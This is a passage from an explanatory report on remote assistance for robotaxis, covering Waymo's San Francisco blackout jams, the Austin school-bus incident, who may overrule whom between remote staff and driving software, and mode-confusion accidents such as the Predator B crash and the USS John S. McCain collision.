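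Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension stopped new rides but did not clear the cars already in the road.

Both the cars and the people they were blocking were waiting for answers from Waymo. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes.

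In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith offered several possible explanations before Waymo had published its own, and labelled them as speculation. One was that companies manage requests badly when there are too many for staff to handle, which makes delays grow beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who answers requests in order of arrival may then release a car that still can't move, because the car blocking it is further down the list. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software (Fortune, 2025). He seems right about the cause of the backlog, although engineers had also written the rule that made the cars send those requests.

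Waymo made two changes that match the remedies in the queue example. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now sets off an internal alert. Staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars the context they lacked and reduces their requests. At a hearing in March 2026, company representatives said that Waymo had also improved its staffing for major incidents and set up a form of triage, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The representatives would not say how long the cars had obstructed traffic or how many staff the company had added. The fire and emergency departments wanted their "avoid the area" notices to go straight into Waymo's software, but Waymo did not commit to this at the hearing.

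Regulators have dealt with only part of the problem. Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies to staff a telephone line on which first responders can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. This shortens the wait for dispatchers but not for cars that need remote help. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026) records that the state's utilities commission asked Waymo for its procedures during major disruptions before approving an expansion of Waymo's service in August. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars might block its trolley tracks. The commission's staff ruled that such objections were outside the scope of the review and that road safety was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles.

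### What the person has to do

An agent who opens a request from a car at a junction with failed traffic signals has to see what is there, understand it, predict what will happen next and act. Human-factors researchers call the first three steps *situation awareness*. The agent must notice the unlit signals and a pedestrian at the kerb, understand that the signals are out of order and that the drivers are taking turns, and predict that the van on the left will go next. She cannot usefully tell the car to proceed until she has done all this, and by then the van may have gone.

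Someone who had been sitting in the car would already know much of this, but a remote agent may have been looking at a street in another city a few seconds earlier. Waymo's agents take requests from a common pool rather than following particular cars, and they spend a few seconds on each request. This spreads the work efficiently, but the agent begins every case with no memory of the trip.

The display therefore has to supply the missing history. At Zoox, another robotaxi company, remote agents can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and see what the software plans to do. They need to see the plan because they can't tell from the scene alone which mistake the car is about to make. Motional's agents get feeds from the exterior cameras and sensors but no video or sound from the cabin, which protects passengers' privacy but also prevents agents from noticing that a passenger is trying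 to get out.

The wording of the software's request also affects how quickly and how well the agent can help. A yes-or-no question is quick to answer, but it directs the agent's attention to one feature of the scene. If the software is wrong about the situation, its question may be about the wrong thing, and a correct answer will not help. An open request such as "what should I do here?" lets the agent notice the real problem but takes longer to answer, so other requests wait longer. Motional's method of sending a proposed plan falls between the two. It works well if agents examine each plan, but people who approve good plans all day may start approving them out of habit.

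Working conditions affect the same four steps. Waymo measures its agents by correctness and handling time, which can conflict when the queue is long. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, gives its agents a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, on shifts of under eight hours. Aurora and May Mobility both train staff to manage fatigue or monitor them for it, but neither company's letter contains data on how accuracy changes over a shift.

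*Takeover time* is the interval between a call and the person's first useful response. For Waymo's requests it averages "a matter of seconds", including transmission and the agent's own thinking. An average this low can still include much longer delays. If 99 requests take 5 seconds each and one takes 5 minutes, the average is still about 8 seconds, but the slow request can leave a car stopped in a junction.

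### Delay on the line

*Latency* is the time that a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the person. It is only one part of takeover time. Senator Markey's office collected these figures from the companies' letters and from later correspondence:

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | not given |
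| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | not given |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | not given |
| Zoox | not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | not given | not given |

The companies may not have measured the same thing. Waymo's figures are medians for transmission alone, and May Mobility gave a range that its connection "generally" stays within.

With a delay of 150 milliseconds each way, a round trip takes 300 milliseconds. In that time, a car covers about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and about 4 metres at 30 mph. With 250 milliseconds each way, the distances are 2.2 and 6.7 metres. The car travels further while the person reacts.

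The distance a car covers during a delay matters in remote driving because the driver steers by a picture of where the car used to be. Senator Markey's office cites a 2019 study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla, which allows remote driving as a last resort, limits it to 10 mph and lets it begin only when the car is stationary. The speed limit reduces how far the car travels during a delay but doesn't shorten the delay.

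The same report found no research and no federal standard that identifies a dangerous latency for remote assistance. The companies argue that latency matters less there because the software drives throughout and can refuse advice that no longer fits the scene. That argument is reasonable for a stationary car. An agent who spends 5 seconds on a question adds ten times as much delay as the round trip to an overseas centre. In those 5 seconds a cyclist at 15 km/h covers about 21 metres, so the scene can change while the agent is thinking, even on a good connection.

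The outcome then depends on whether the software detects the change. In Austin, the software did not correct a wrong answer about a school bus, although nobody has shown that latency was a factor.

### Giving control back

In remote assistance the software never gives up the driving, so there is little control to return, but the exchange still needs a definite end. If the car solves its problem while the agent is thinking, her answer is out of date when it arrives. "Go now", sent about one gap in the traffic, could be dangerous if the car applied it to the next. May Mobility's system guards against this by blocking expired commands, although the company's letter lists the safeguard under cybersecurity. A simple version would give each answer a time limit and discard it once the limit had passed.

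The safest time to return control after remote driving is when the vehicle is stationary, because it is then harmless if neither the remote driver nor the software steers for a moment. The software also needs to reassess its surroundings, since the driver may have crossed a kerb or entered a lane that the map marks as closed. Software that would never have gone there may be unable to plan a way out. If so, it should not resume control and should keep the remote driver connected.

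Remote agents also have information to pass back. An agent who guides one car around a fallen tree has learnt something the next car will need. If each car is treated as a separate case, the next agent starts from nothing. Smith suspected that this habit made the San Francisco jams harder to clear. Waymo's regional blackout marker lets one person pass what they know to many cars at once.

### When the link fails

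A vehicle may lose its connection before it requests help, while it waits for a response, or after a person has told it to start a manoeuvre. The last case is the hardest to handle. If our delivery robot loses its video link halfway along the temporary lane, it can finish the route that the operator approved, go back, or stop among the cyclists. Someone has to decide in advance which it will do, because nobody will be able to instruct it at the time.

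The companies gave Markey somewhat different answers about lost connections:

- Waymo's cars can continue driving until they find an appropriate place to pull over.
- Motional's cars move to a safe position or hold one, and come to a controlled stop.
- Nuro's vehicles "automatically come to a safe state", which its letter does not define further.
- Aurora requires that a truck stay safe if no specialist answers for any reason, for example by pulling off the freeway.

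Markey's office read such designs as an admission that the vehicles depend on people, while Motional described its own stop as a precaution. Both may be true, because a car that can park without help does not need a person to be safe at that moment but may need one to finish the journey.

These plans also seem better suited to one car losing its connection than to many losing it at once. When one car pulls over, the company can send someone to collect it. A disaster that disables the mobile network would cut off every car in the district at once, and staff could not easily drive there. Smith pointed out that if the San Francisco blackout had also taken down all wireless communication, the cars could have received no remote assistance. Backup connections through a second network help only if the same power cut does not disable both networks.

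### Whether stopping is safe

A stopped car is exposed to traffic for as long as it stands there, so the risk grows with the wait. Stopping is usually the best choice for a car that is about to hit something, but engineers often treat it as safe in every case. In the queue example, the time to an answer rose from 20 seconds to 4.6 minutes, which is nearly 14 times as long in the middle of a junction. The same stopping rule that was cautious when agents were free became hazardous once cars had to queue for them.

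Where a vehicle stops also matters. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped at about the same time in Wuhan, some on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours (Gioino (2026)). One man told City News Service that his car had stopped in the middle of a ring road while large trucks sped past on both sides (*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*). His video showed the car's emergency line repeatedly disconnecting his calls.

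Police reported no injuries and blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported minor collisions and a suspected fault that had triggered safety stops. If a fault did trigger them, the cars stopped as their designers intended, and the result was still dangerous. Nothing published so far shows that a lost link was the cause. GDN Online reported that the doors could be opened, but some passengers were reluctant to step out into heavy traffic.

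A vehicle may also stop because it physically cannot continue. Over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa (2026), *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). A better rule for when to call a remote assistant, or more assistants, would not have moved cars with empty batteries.

Smith has argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition should set a minimum standard, so that not every halt qualifies. This affects how regulators classify the cars. Under the SAE standard, a "level 4" system must reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a "level 3" system may rely on a person to take over. Smith holds that a car arguably belongs in level 3 if it pauses in a live lane to wait for advice where a human driver would not. One objection is that confused human drivers also stop in odd places,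 but they rarely do so in the hundreds, and a police officer can usually get one to move by knocking on the window.

Engineers can make stopping safer by having the car request help earlier. If it sends the request while approaching a dark junction, it can wait at the kerb, where a slow answer does little harm. Engineers can also set a default for when no answer comes. After 30 seconds, for example, the car might cross as it would at any four-way stop, or turn right and find another route. Either default adds some risk that the software will make a mistake without human help, but reduces the risk to everyone stuck behind the car.

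The agents have no say in that exchange. An agent who reached a car's request ten minutes late on 20 December had the authority to answer it but could not have answered sooner, so blaming her for the delay would break the engineers' rule that responsibility should not exceed ability. The people who set the threshold, the staffing and the default could all have foreseen a long queue. At the March hearing, Waymo's manager for incident response accepted "full responsibility" for the communication gaps on the evening of 20 December. That statement applies more clearly to the unanswered telephone than to the waiting cars.

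## Who can overrule whom in a robotaxi

A remote agent who responds to a car in time may still be unable to make it move, because at most companies the car's software can reject the agent's instructions. At Tesla, a remote agent can sometimes take over the driving. Much of what the public knows about these rules comes from Senator Markey's inquiry, in which he asked the companies whether their remote staff may only advise a vehicle or may also change its path, and whether the staff ever drive it.

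### What each company allows

The companies' letters to Markey describe these rules:

| Company | What remote staff may do | Remote driving? | What the vehicle's software does with their input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice when a truck requests it | No | Acts on it only if and when it finds a safe way |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve ones the vehicle proposes | No | Must validate it; can reject, adjust or delay it |
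| Motional | Approve the car's plan, suggest another path, or direct it to a safe stop | No | Checks the surroundings again before moving |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | No | Overrides input that could create a risk |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car a short way, change its destination | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Must grant access before a person can drive |
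| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | No, but a special team can prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph | Uses or rejects it |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest paths | No | Decides whether and how to follow it |

In several of these arrangements, an unusual manoeuvre needs approval from both the remote agent and the driving software. May Mobility's agents can approve choices that take the vehicle outside its pre-approved driving behaviour. Their approval is therefore both advice and permission, but they cannot force the manoeuvre because the software must also accept it.

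When the software can refuse a remote human's guidance, the car can get stuck. The software requests help because it may have misidentified something in the scene, but the same software then evaluates the answer. If it mistakes a plastic bag for a rock, it may refuse a good path over the bag. Motional may then send someone to the car. Tesla says it allows remote driving to avoid such waits.

Waymo has built a tool for moving a car that has stopped next to the shoulder of a fast road and needs to get fully out of the lane. A specially trained agent in the United States can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. In February 2026 Waymo wrote that nobody had used the tool outside training. The tool comes close to remote driving because a person would decide when the car moves, but Waymo does not classify it that way.

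Senator Edward J. Markey's office reported that all seven companies had promised their software would ignore dangerous advice. Tesla's published letter is less explicit about this than the other six. It lists conditions for accepting a remote command, such as a good connection and working vehicle systems, but no check on whether the command itself is wise.

### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus, then passed it. According to the NTSB, the bus was picking up pupils at about 7:55 a.m. on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane. The bus's red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

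The Waymo car, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo software queried remote assistance about whether the bus had active signals, and before an agent answered, another vehicle drove past in the lane to the right of the Waymo car. The agent mistakenly answered "No", and the Waymo car passed the bus, followed by the vehicle behind it. Six vehicles broke the rule in all, so the mistake was common among human drivers that morning, but the Waymo car would have avoided it by continuing to wait.

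Nobody has explained publicly why the agent said no. Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither seems a likely explanation. Waymo exempts only overseas staff from the US licence requirement, and this agent was in Michigan. The stop arms were out both before and after the answer, so a picture a second old would probably have shown them too. A poor camera angle, a hurried glance or a misread question would all fit the known facts equally well.

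The NTSB later expanded its investigation to include a Waymo car that passed an Austin school bus on 25 March (Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*). The agency's account of the January case was still preliminary in September 2026 and gave no probable cause, which is normal for the NTSB. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months and noted that the NTSB can only recommend changes.

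The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle recalls, has more power. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars could pass school buses after first slowing or stopping, and said it had finished updating the cars in November. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to check whether the update had worked, since most of the reported incidents came after it (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*). Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools another six.

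It is unclear how many of these cases involved a remote agent. If the software failed to recognise the bus, engineers can work on recognition. But if it stopped and then followed an agent's wrong answer, better recognition would help only if it also led the software to request help less often or give the answer less weight.

Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires somebody to notice the violation. Koopman observed that so many reports came from Austin because its buses have enforcement cameras, whereas Atlanta relied on people who happened to see a car go past.

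### Why the power to refuse did not help

Waymo's software was permitted to reject the agent's answer but did not. The NTSB has not said why. The explanation here is an inference from how the companies describe their systems.

A car can check a proposed path against its own sensors. In one example Waymo gave Markey, a remote agent suggested a path and the software delayed taking it because a cyclist was about to enter it. The agent may not have noticed the cyclist, but the software had separate information from the car's sensors. Two approvals are safer than one when each party can catch the other's mistakes.

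In Austin, the software sent the remote agent a factual question because its own evidence was inconclusive, so it had no better source against which to check the reply. The path past the bus may also have been physically clear, and if so, a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong. The car needed to wait because of what the lights and stop arms meant, and the agent had just reported, incorrectly, that they were not active.

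An invented calculation shows how much a single answer can change. Suppose that the software puts the probability of active signals at 0.7, and that agents answer such questions wrongly 2 times in 100, whichever answer is correct. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a "No" is:

(0.7 × 0.02) / (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98) ≈ 0.045

The software first rated the signals as probably active and now rates them as almost certainly inactive. The car would pass the bus if its rule were to go whenever the probability of active signals is below 0.5, but it would keep waiting if the rule required a probability below 0.01.

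The stricter rule seems right here because a child may be crossing and a bus usually finishes loading within a minute or so. Engineers could let the agent's "stay stopped" take effect at once but require further support for "go". A second agent's "No" would lower the probability to about 0.001 if the two agents made mistakes independently, but they may not, because both would be looking at the same pictures.

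Requiring a second agent to confirm a "go" makes remote help less useful to the car. If a parked bus has a faulty light that keeps flashing, the first agent may be right that the car can go, but the car would still wait until a second agent had looked. Extra confirmations of this kind filled the queue during the San Francisco blackout. A stricter rule therefore makes most sense for a short list of situations in which a wrong "go" could kill someone and the wait is brief.

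### When the remote person drives

Tesla's arrangement reverses the order of authority partway through. The software decides whether to let a remote person in. The person then steers, and the software's role, as Tesla described it to Markey, is to enforce limits such as the 10 mph cap. Tesla has reported several crashes in which a remote person was driving:

- In July 2025 a car in Austin would not move forward, and the safety monitor, a Tesla employee on board, asked for help. The remote driver took control, accelerated, turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.
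- In January 2026 a safety monitor in Austin asked for help with navigation. The remote driver hit a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph.
- In May 2026 a car stopped on a dead-end road in Houston. The remote driver took it onto a grassy slope while trying to get it out and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

These details come from Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that no passengers were on board in the first two crashes. The Houston crash caused minor damage and no injuries.

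By November 2026, the number of reported Tesla robotaxi crashes involving remote driving had reached five. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) reviewed NHTSA's crash data and found that in four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the remote person took over. Motorhead is a pseudonymous analyst and a critic of Tesla, but the count relies on Tesla's own descriptions of the crashes. The same search found no remote driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, which is expected because neither company allows it.

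Both Austin crashes happened below the 10 mph cap and with an employee in the car. The cap probably limited the damage, but it could not help the remote driver detect the fence. It would be useful to know whether the software detected the fence and whether it still had the power to brake. If it had that power, it failed to use it; otherwise, Tesla had removed a safeguard while a remote driver was in control.

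One reason to remove the software's power to brake against a remote driver is that a car stopped by a falsely detected obstacle can be moved only by someone who can overrule the software. As a compromise, the software could brake by default during remote driving, and the driver could cancel the braking with a separate, deliberate command. The braking would warn a driver who had not seen the fence, but a driver who knew that the "obstacle" was tall grass could continue.

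Electrek noted that every remote intervention in a Tesla crash report had ended in a collision. This is to be expected, because crash reports leave out the interventions that went well. Remote drivers also get the hardest cases, since Tesla calls on them only after the alternatives have failed. Five crashes show that a low speed limit alone does not make remote driving safe, but they cannot show how risky each attempt is.

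Remote driving may become more important to Tesla as its cars change. On 3 September 2026 the company began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*), so a police officer who finds one in the road cannot simply get in and drive it away.

### Whether to move after a collision

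Deciding who has authority to move a car is a different problem when the car has just hit someone, because moving it may clear the road or may injure the person again. In the best-known case, in San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her along the road.

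Cruise had a remote operations centre in Arizona, as Koopman noted in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*. Remote staff could have prevented the second movement if the car had needed their permission to make it. Without such a rule, a staff member would have had to receive the alert, find the right camera view, realise that someone was under the car and send a stop command before the car pulled away. Probably no one could do this reliably, because a pull-over takes only a few seconds and the pedestrian may not be visible on any camera.

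Waymo told Markey that its collision alerts should reach remote staff in about 100 milliseconds, but that its software will pull the car over after a collision with or without their confirmation. Pulling over makes sense after a scraped bumper on a fast road, but after a collision with a pedestrian, the safer default is to stay put until someone knows where the pedestrian is.

A collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 came closer to that default. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph hit a nine-year-old girl who had run out between stopped vehicles near her school. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately, and the girl walked to the kerb with minor injuries. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the side of the road, where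 it waited for the police. The agent could not have prevented the impact, but had enough time and information to help decide when the car should move again.

### Whether advice counts as driving

Waymo and its critics disagree about whether the agent's work in the Austin case counts as part of driving. Koopman, the self-driving safety expert, says in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that remote assistants do part of the driving. Waymo had told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that its vehicle is always in charge of the dynamic driving task and that a remote person's information is "just one additional input".

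Koopman replied that being in charge of a task is different from performing all of it. Someone who tells a car the colour of a traffic light has done some of the watching and interpreting that driving requires. He added that an accelerator pedal is also one of many inputs to the computer that controls a modern car, and nobody concludes that the person pressing it is not driving.

The pedal comparison is persuasive about the agent's influence but less so about timing. A driver controls a pedal continuously and can react when a child steps out, whereas a Waymo agent answers one question and moves on. Waymo stressed to Markey that it does not rely on its agents to avoid collisions. The newsletter Changing Lanes defends the company on similar grounds, arguing that the software consults a source it treats as trustworthy, then makes the decision itself and remains responsible for it.

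The industry's best-practice document, which AVSC published in 2023, supports the same position. As Interiano summarised it for Markey, remote assistance cannot perform safety-critical functions, and the software alone determines how to carry out a suggestion safely. Waymo hired TÜV SÜD, a certification company, to audit its remote assistance programme in 2025, and reported that its practices conformed to the document. The audit is useful evidence that Waymo's staff are not secretly steering, but it cannot settle the dispute with Koopman because the auditors applied the definition he rejects. Koopman has since written that the document "needs a lot of work" and has proposed his own classification of remote roles as a better basis for a future standard (*What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*).

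He has also suggested that a Waymo car might count as a "level 2" system for the few tens of seconds in which it seeks help, and as level 4 again afterwards. In a level 2 car, the software steers and controls the speed while a human driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. The level 2 label would rightly reflect the car's dependence on a person during that time. But it would give the agent a driver's duties without a brake pedal or a continuous view of the road, a mismatch that the engineers' rule about responsibility, authority and ability is meant to prevent.

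Koopman's *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* uses a fixed-route shuttle to show how hard it is to separate a remote driver from a remote assistant. In an adapted version of the example, a shuttle follows a painted line and brakes by itself for anything in its way, while a remote person only presses "go" at each junction. She never steers, and under the SAE definitions she could well be an assistant. But if the shuttle's sensors cannot see far enough along the crossing road, her decision to press the button determines whether a fast car hits it.

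*Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* lists six jobs that people do around such machines: operator, supervisor, decision-maker, responder, standby and maintainer. Each can affect safety, whether or not anyone would call the person a driver. On this list, the agent in the Austin case was a decision-maker, and the one who called the emergency services in Santa Monica was mainly a responder. This seems more useful than choosing between two labels. Waymo has the better reading of the SAE definitions, under which advice is not driving, but those definitions do not show that the advice is harmless or that the software can detect bad advice.

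Koopman also objects to how the companies describe responsibility. Motional, for example, wrote that its automated system "remains responsible" for the whole driving task. Koopman points out that a car is not a legal person, so it cannot be legally responsible for anything. If the remote agent is not responsible either, the statement does not identify who is.

### What the missing figures would show

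None of the companies has disclosed its request rate. Waymo told Markey that software improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile, but it also withheld the share of requests that change what a car does.

The number of requests alone would not show how safe the arrangement is. The number of wrong answers that cars act on each week depends on four quantities:

wrong answers acted on = M × q × e × (1 − s)

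Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week. Suppose remote agents answer one request per 1,000 miles, one answer in 1,000 is wrong, and the software rejects 90 percent of the wrong answers. The cars would then act on a wrong answer about 21 times a year. At one request per 100 miles, they would do so about four times a week. If the software could not check the answers at all, as may have been the case in Austin, both figures would be ten times as high.

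Waymo has published M but not the other three. The refusal rate, s, matters most to the dispute about authority because every company's assurance depends on it. Waymo could measure it by sending deliberately wrong answers to cars in simulation and counting how many the cars refuse, with paths and facts counted separately. Waymo told Markey that it validates that its cars refuse unsafe paths with every software release, but it gave no results.

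Waymo reported that its cars had 90 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers over their first 127 million driverless miles. That figure covers the software together with the remote agents who help it. It is good evidence that the combination has been safe on average, but it doesn't show how safe the cars would be with fewer agents per car or less capable ones.

Crash statistics also miss mistakes that hurt nobody. The wrong answer in Austin caused no collision, and it came to light in a case where the bus had stop-arm cameras. Markey had asked each company to describe any crash or near-miss to which remote assistance contributed. Motional reported none. Waymo answered on 17 February, five weeks after its car passed the bus, and declined to give the information because it was commercially confidential.

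## When person and machine disagree about who is in control

Rules about who may overrule whom work only if people know who has control at any given moment. A remote driver who thinks the software will still brake for obstacles may drive more boldly than one who knows it won't. This kind of mistake, called mode confusion, has contributed to accidents in the air and at sea, two of which investigators have reconstructed almost second by second.

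### From caps lock to the cockpit

A *mode* is a setting that changes how a machine responds to the same input. With caps lock on, for example, the A key produces a capital letter. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman wrote about "mode errors" in everyday devices and computer programs. In a mode error, a person does something that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. The book chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* points out that a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a machine that responds differently to the same input in each mode. Calling it just "human error" or just "machine failure" therefore leaves out half of what went wrong.

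A typist changes the mode herself when she hits caps lock, but an autopilot can change modes without a new command, for instance when the aircraft reaches an altitude that the crew selected minutes earlier. Sarter and Woods (1993), who titled one of their papers "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?", argued that each additional mode gives pilots more to keep track of, including what the automation will do next.

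People can also change modes by accident. On 23 February 2019, an Atlas Air Boeing 767 descended rapidly from about 6,000 feet and crashed near Houston, killing all three people on board. One of the safety issues in the NTSB's *Rapid Descent and Crash into Water, Atlas Air Inc. Flight 3591* (2020) is the inadvertent activation of go-around mode, which crews use to abandon a landing and climb away. The investigators also examined the crew's performance and how airlines hire pilots, so the mode change was only part of the explanation. Barshi, writing about such "automation surprises" in aviation, notes that people still struggle to supervise automated systems despite decades of research.

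### Four causes

Mode confusion can begin with a change the operator did not command. Suppose the delivery robot's software takes back control whenever the operator does not touch the joystick for ten seconds. She pauses to study the pictures, and the robot drives off. In the valve experiment by Small, Lee and Mann, the software also took over by itself, but the operators could tell because it locked them out. A change is harder to notice if the machine keeps doing roughly what the operator expected.

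The display may also fail to show whether the operator or the policy is in control. If the camera pictures look the same either way, she can only find out by moving the joystick and watching for a response. This is risky near traffic, especially over a delayed link.

A third cause is a control that does different things in different modes. A trigger on the operator's game controller might zoom the camera while the policy drives and accelerate the robot while she drives. If she has the mode wrong, an attempt to get a closer look at a cyclist could send the robot towards him. (The user of a software agent can make a similar mistake by asking for an email in the belief that the agent can only write drafts.)

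Finally, two people may each think the other is in control. At a shift change, the outgoing operator might log off because her colleague has sat down, while he is still waiting for her to transfer the case. Neither is then controlling the robot, although both are on the staff list.

A large label reading "REMOTE" would solve only part of this problem. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* distinguishes between misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how the machine behaves in it, and having difficulty predicting what the machine will do. An operator could read the label correctly and still not know that a ten-second pause would end remote control.

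### The Predator B near Nogales

In the early hours of 25 April 2006, a pilot in a ground station at an Arizona army airfield was flying a Predator B, an unmanned aircraft owned by US Customs and Border Protection. The pilot worked for the aircraft's manufacturer, General Atomics. The pilot flew the aircraft from one of the station's two nearly identical consoles, and a Border Patrol agent ran its camera from the other.

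Both consoles had a "condition lever", but its function depended on which console was flying the aircraft:

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the camera console |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the engine's fuel valve | Widens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve, which stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

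Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle.

Some time after 3 a.m., the pilot's lower screen went blank and came back with frozen data, so he decided to move control to the camera console. The agent got up and left the station. The checklist required a pilot in each seat and required the pilot to match the new console's levers to the old console's before moving control. He later told investigators that he was in a hurry and did not use the checklist. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) records that control moved at 3:32:57 and that the lever was in the stop position one second later. At 3:33:01 the console displayed an engine failure warning.

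The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. Engine readings normally appear on the pilot's main display, but camera operators don't need them, so they were missing from the console he had moved to. The engine warning was on a lower display, listed among other warnings in no order of priority. An alarm also sounded, but the station used the same tone for every fault, and a technician in the room thought it meant they had lost the satellite link.

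According to the technician, the pilot then said that the second console had frozen too, although it had not. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) concluded from the recorded data that he should have been able to restart the engine if he could have diagnosed the failure quickly.

Instead, the technician cut the data link, as he and the pilot had decided. A Predator B that loses its link should climb and fly a preset course until someone reconnects. This one could not climb without an engine, and its software could not reopen the fuel valve. The pilot had in effect handed control to a system that could not fix the problem. The aircraft glided down until the terrain blocked its radio signal. To save battery power, it had also switched off the transponder that showed air traffic controllers its position and the satellite link that served as the backup means of control.

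An instructor pilot came over from a nearby hangar, looked at the console and saw that the levers were in the wrong position, but by then nobody could reach the aircraft. It crashed within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor. Customs and Border Protection had approved him to fly the aircraft only with an instructor in the ground station. He had 519 hours on the Predator A but only 27 on the Predator B. The Predator A's console has no condition lever to match, and his training records listed no specific training in switching consoles.

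The pilot made the final mistake, but the lever's two functions had made it likely, and other people had had chances to prevent the accident. A log in the ground station recorded 16 console freezes since December, and two had occurred just before this flight. In July 2004, a Coast Guard crew accidentally shut down the engine of a very similar aircraft after switching operating positions, but was able to restart it. Carrigan, Long and colleagues, in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, argued that the NTSB had left many such "latent errors" unaddressed.

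### The USS John S. McCain

In the second accident, control again moved between two stations without the people at either one understanding what had been transferred, although no remote operator or learned policy was involved. On 21 August 2017, the US destroyer John S. McCain was entering the busy Singapore Strait before dawn at about 20 knots. At 5:19 a.m. the captain noticed that the helmsman was struggling to steer and adjust the throttles at the same time. He ordered the helmsman to keep steering and told the sailor at the "lee helm" station beside him to take over the throttles.

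During the transfer, somebody moved the steering to the lee helm as well. Soule, summarising the investigators' findings in *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, notes that it is unclear who did this. The lee helmsman and a supervisor both said they had been transferring the throttles.

The steering was in "backup manual" mode, which allowed any station to take control without the other station's agreement. In the computer-assisted modes, people at both stations had to act to transfer control. The written guidance made computer-assisted steering the normal choice, but the captain preferred backup manual because he thought it gave a more direct connection. He said other captains preferred it too.

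The transfer gave the lee helmsman control of the steering without his knowledge, and it centred the rudder. The helmsman had been holding the rudder 1 to 4 degrees to the right to stay on course, so the ship began to turn left, and he reported that he had lost steering. "Steering was never physically lost", according to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*.

The first step of the emergency procedure was to press an override button, which would have given the helmsman his steering back. He did not press it because he thought it would send control to a station at the stern. The officer in charge of the watch skipped the step because she believed the button only selected backup manual mode, which was already on. Paradies (2019), in *The Blame Root Cause*, explains that this was true of the helm but not of the lee helm, where the steering now was. According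 to the NTSB's findings, reproduced in PassageMaker, pressing the button at that point would probably have prevented the collision.

The transfer had also uncoupled the ship's two propeller throttles, which normally moved together. When the captain ordered the ship to slow, the lee helmsman slowed only the left propeller. The right one stayed at its 20-knot setting for another 68 seconds, which turned the ship further left, towards the tanker Alnic MC.

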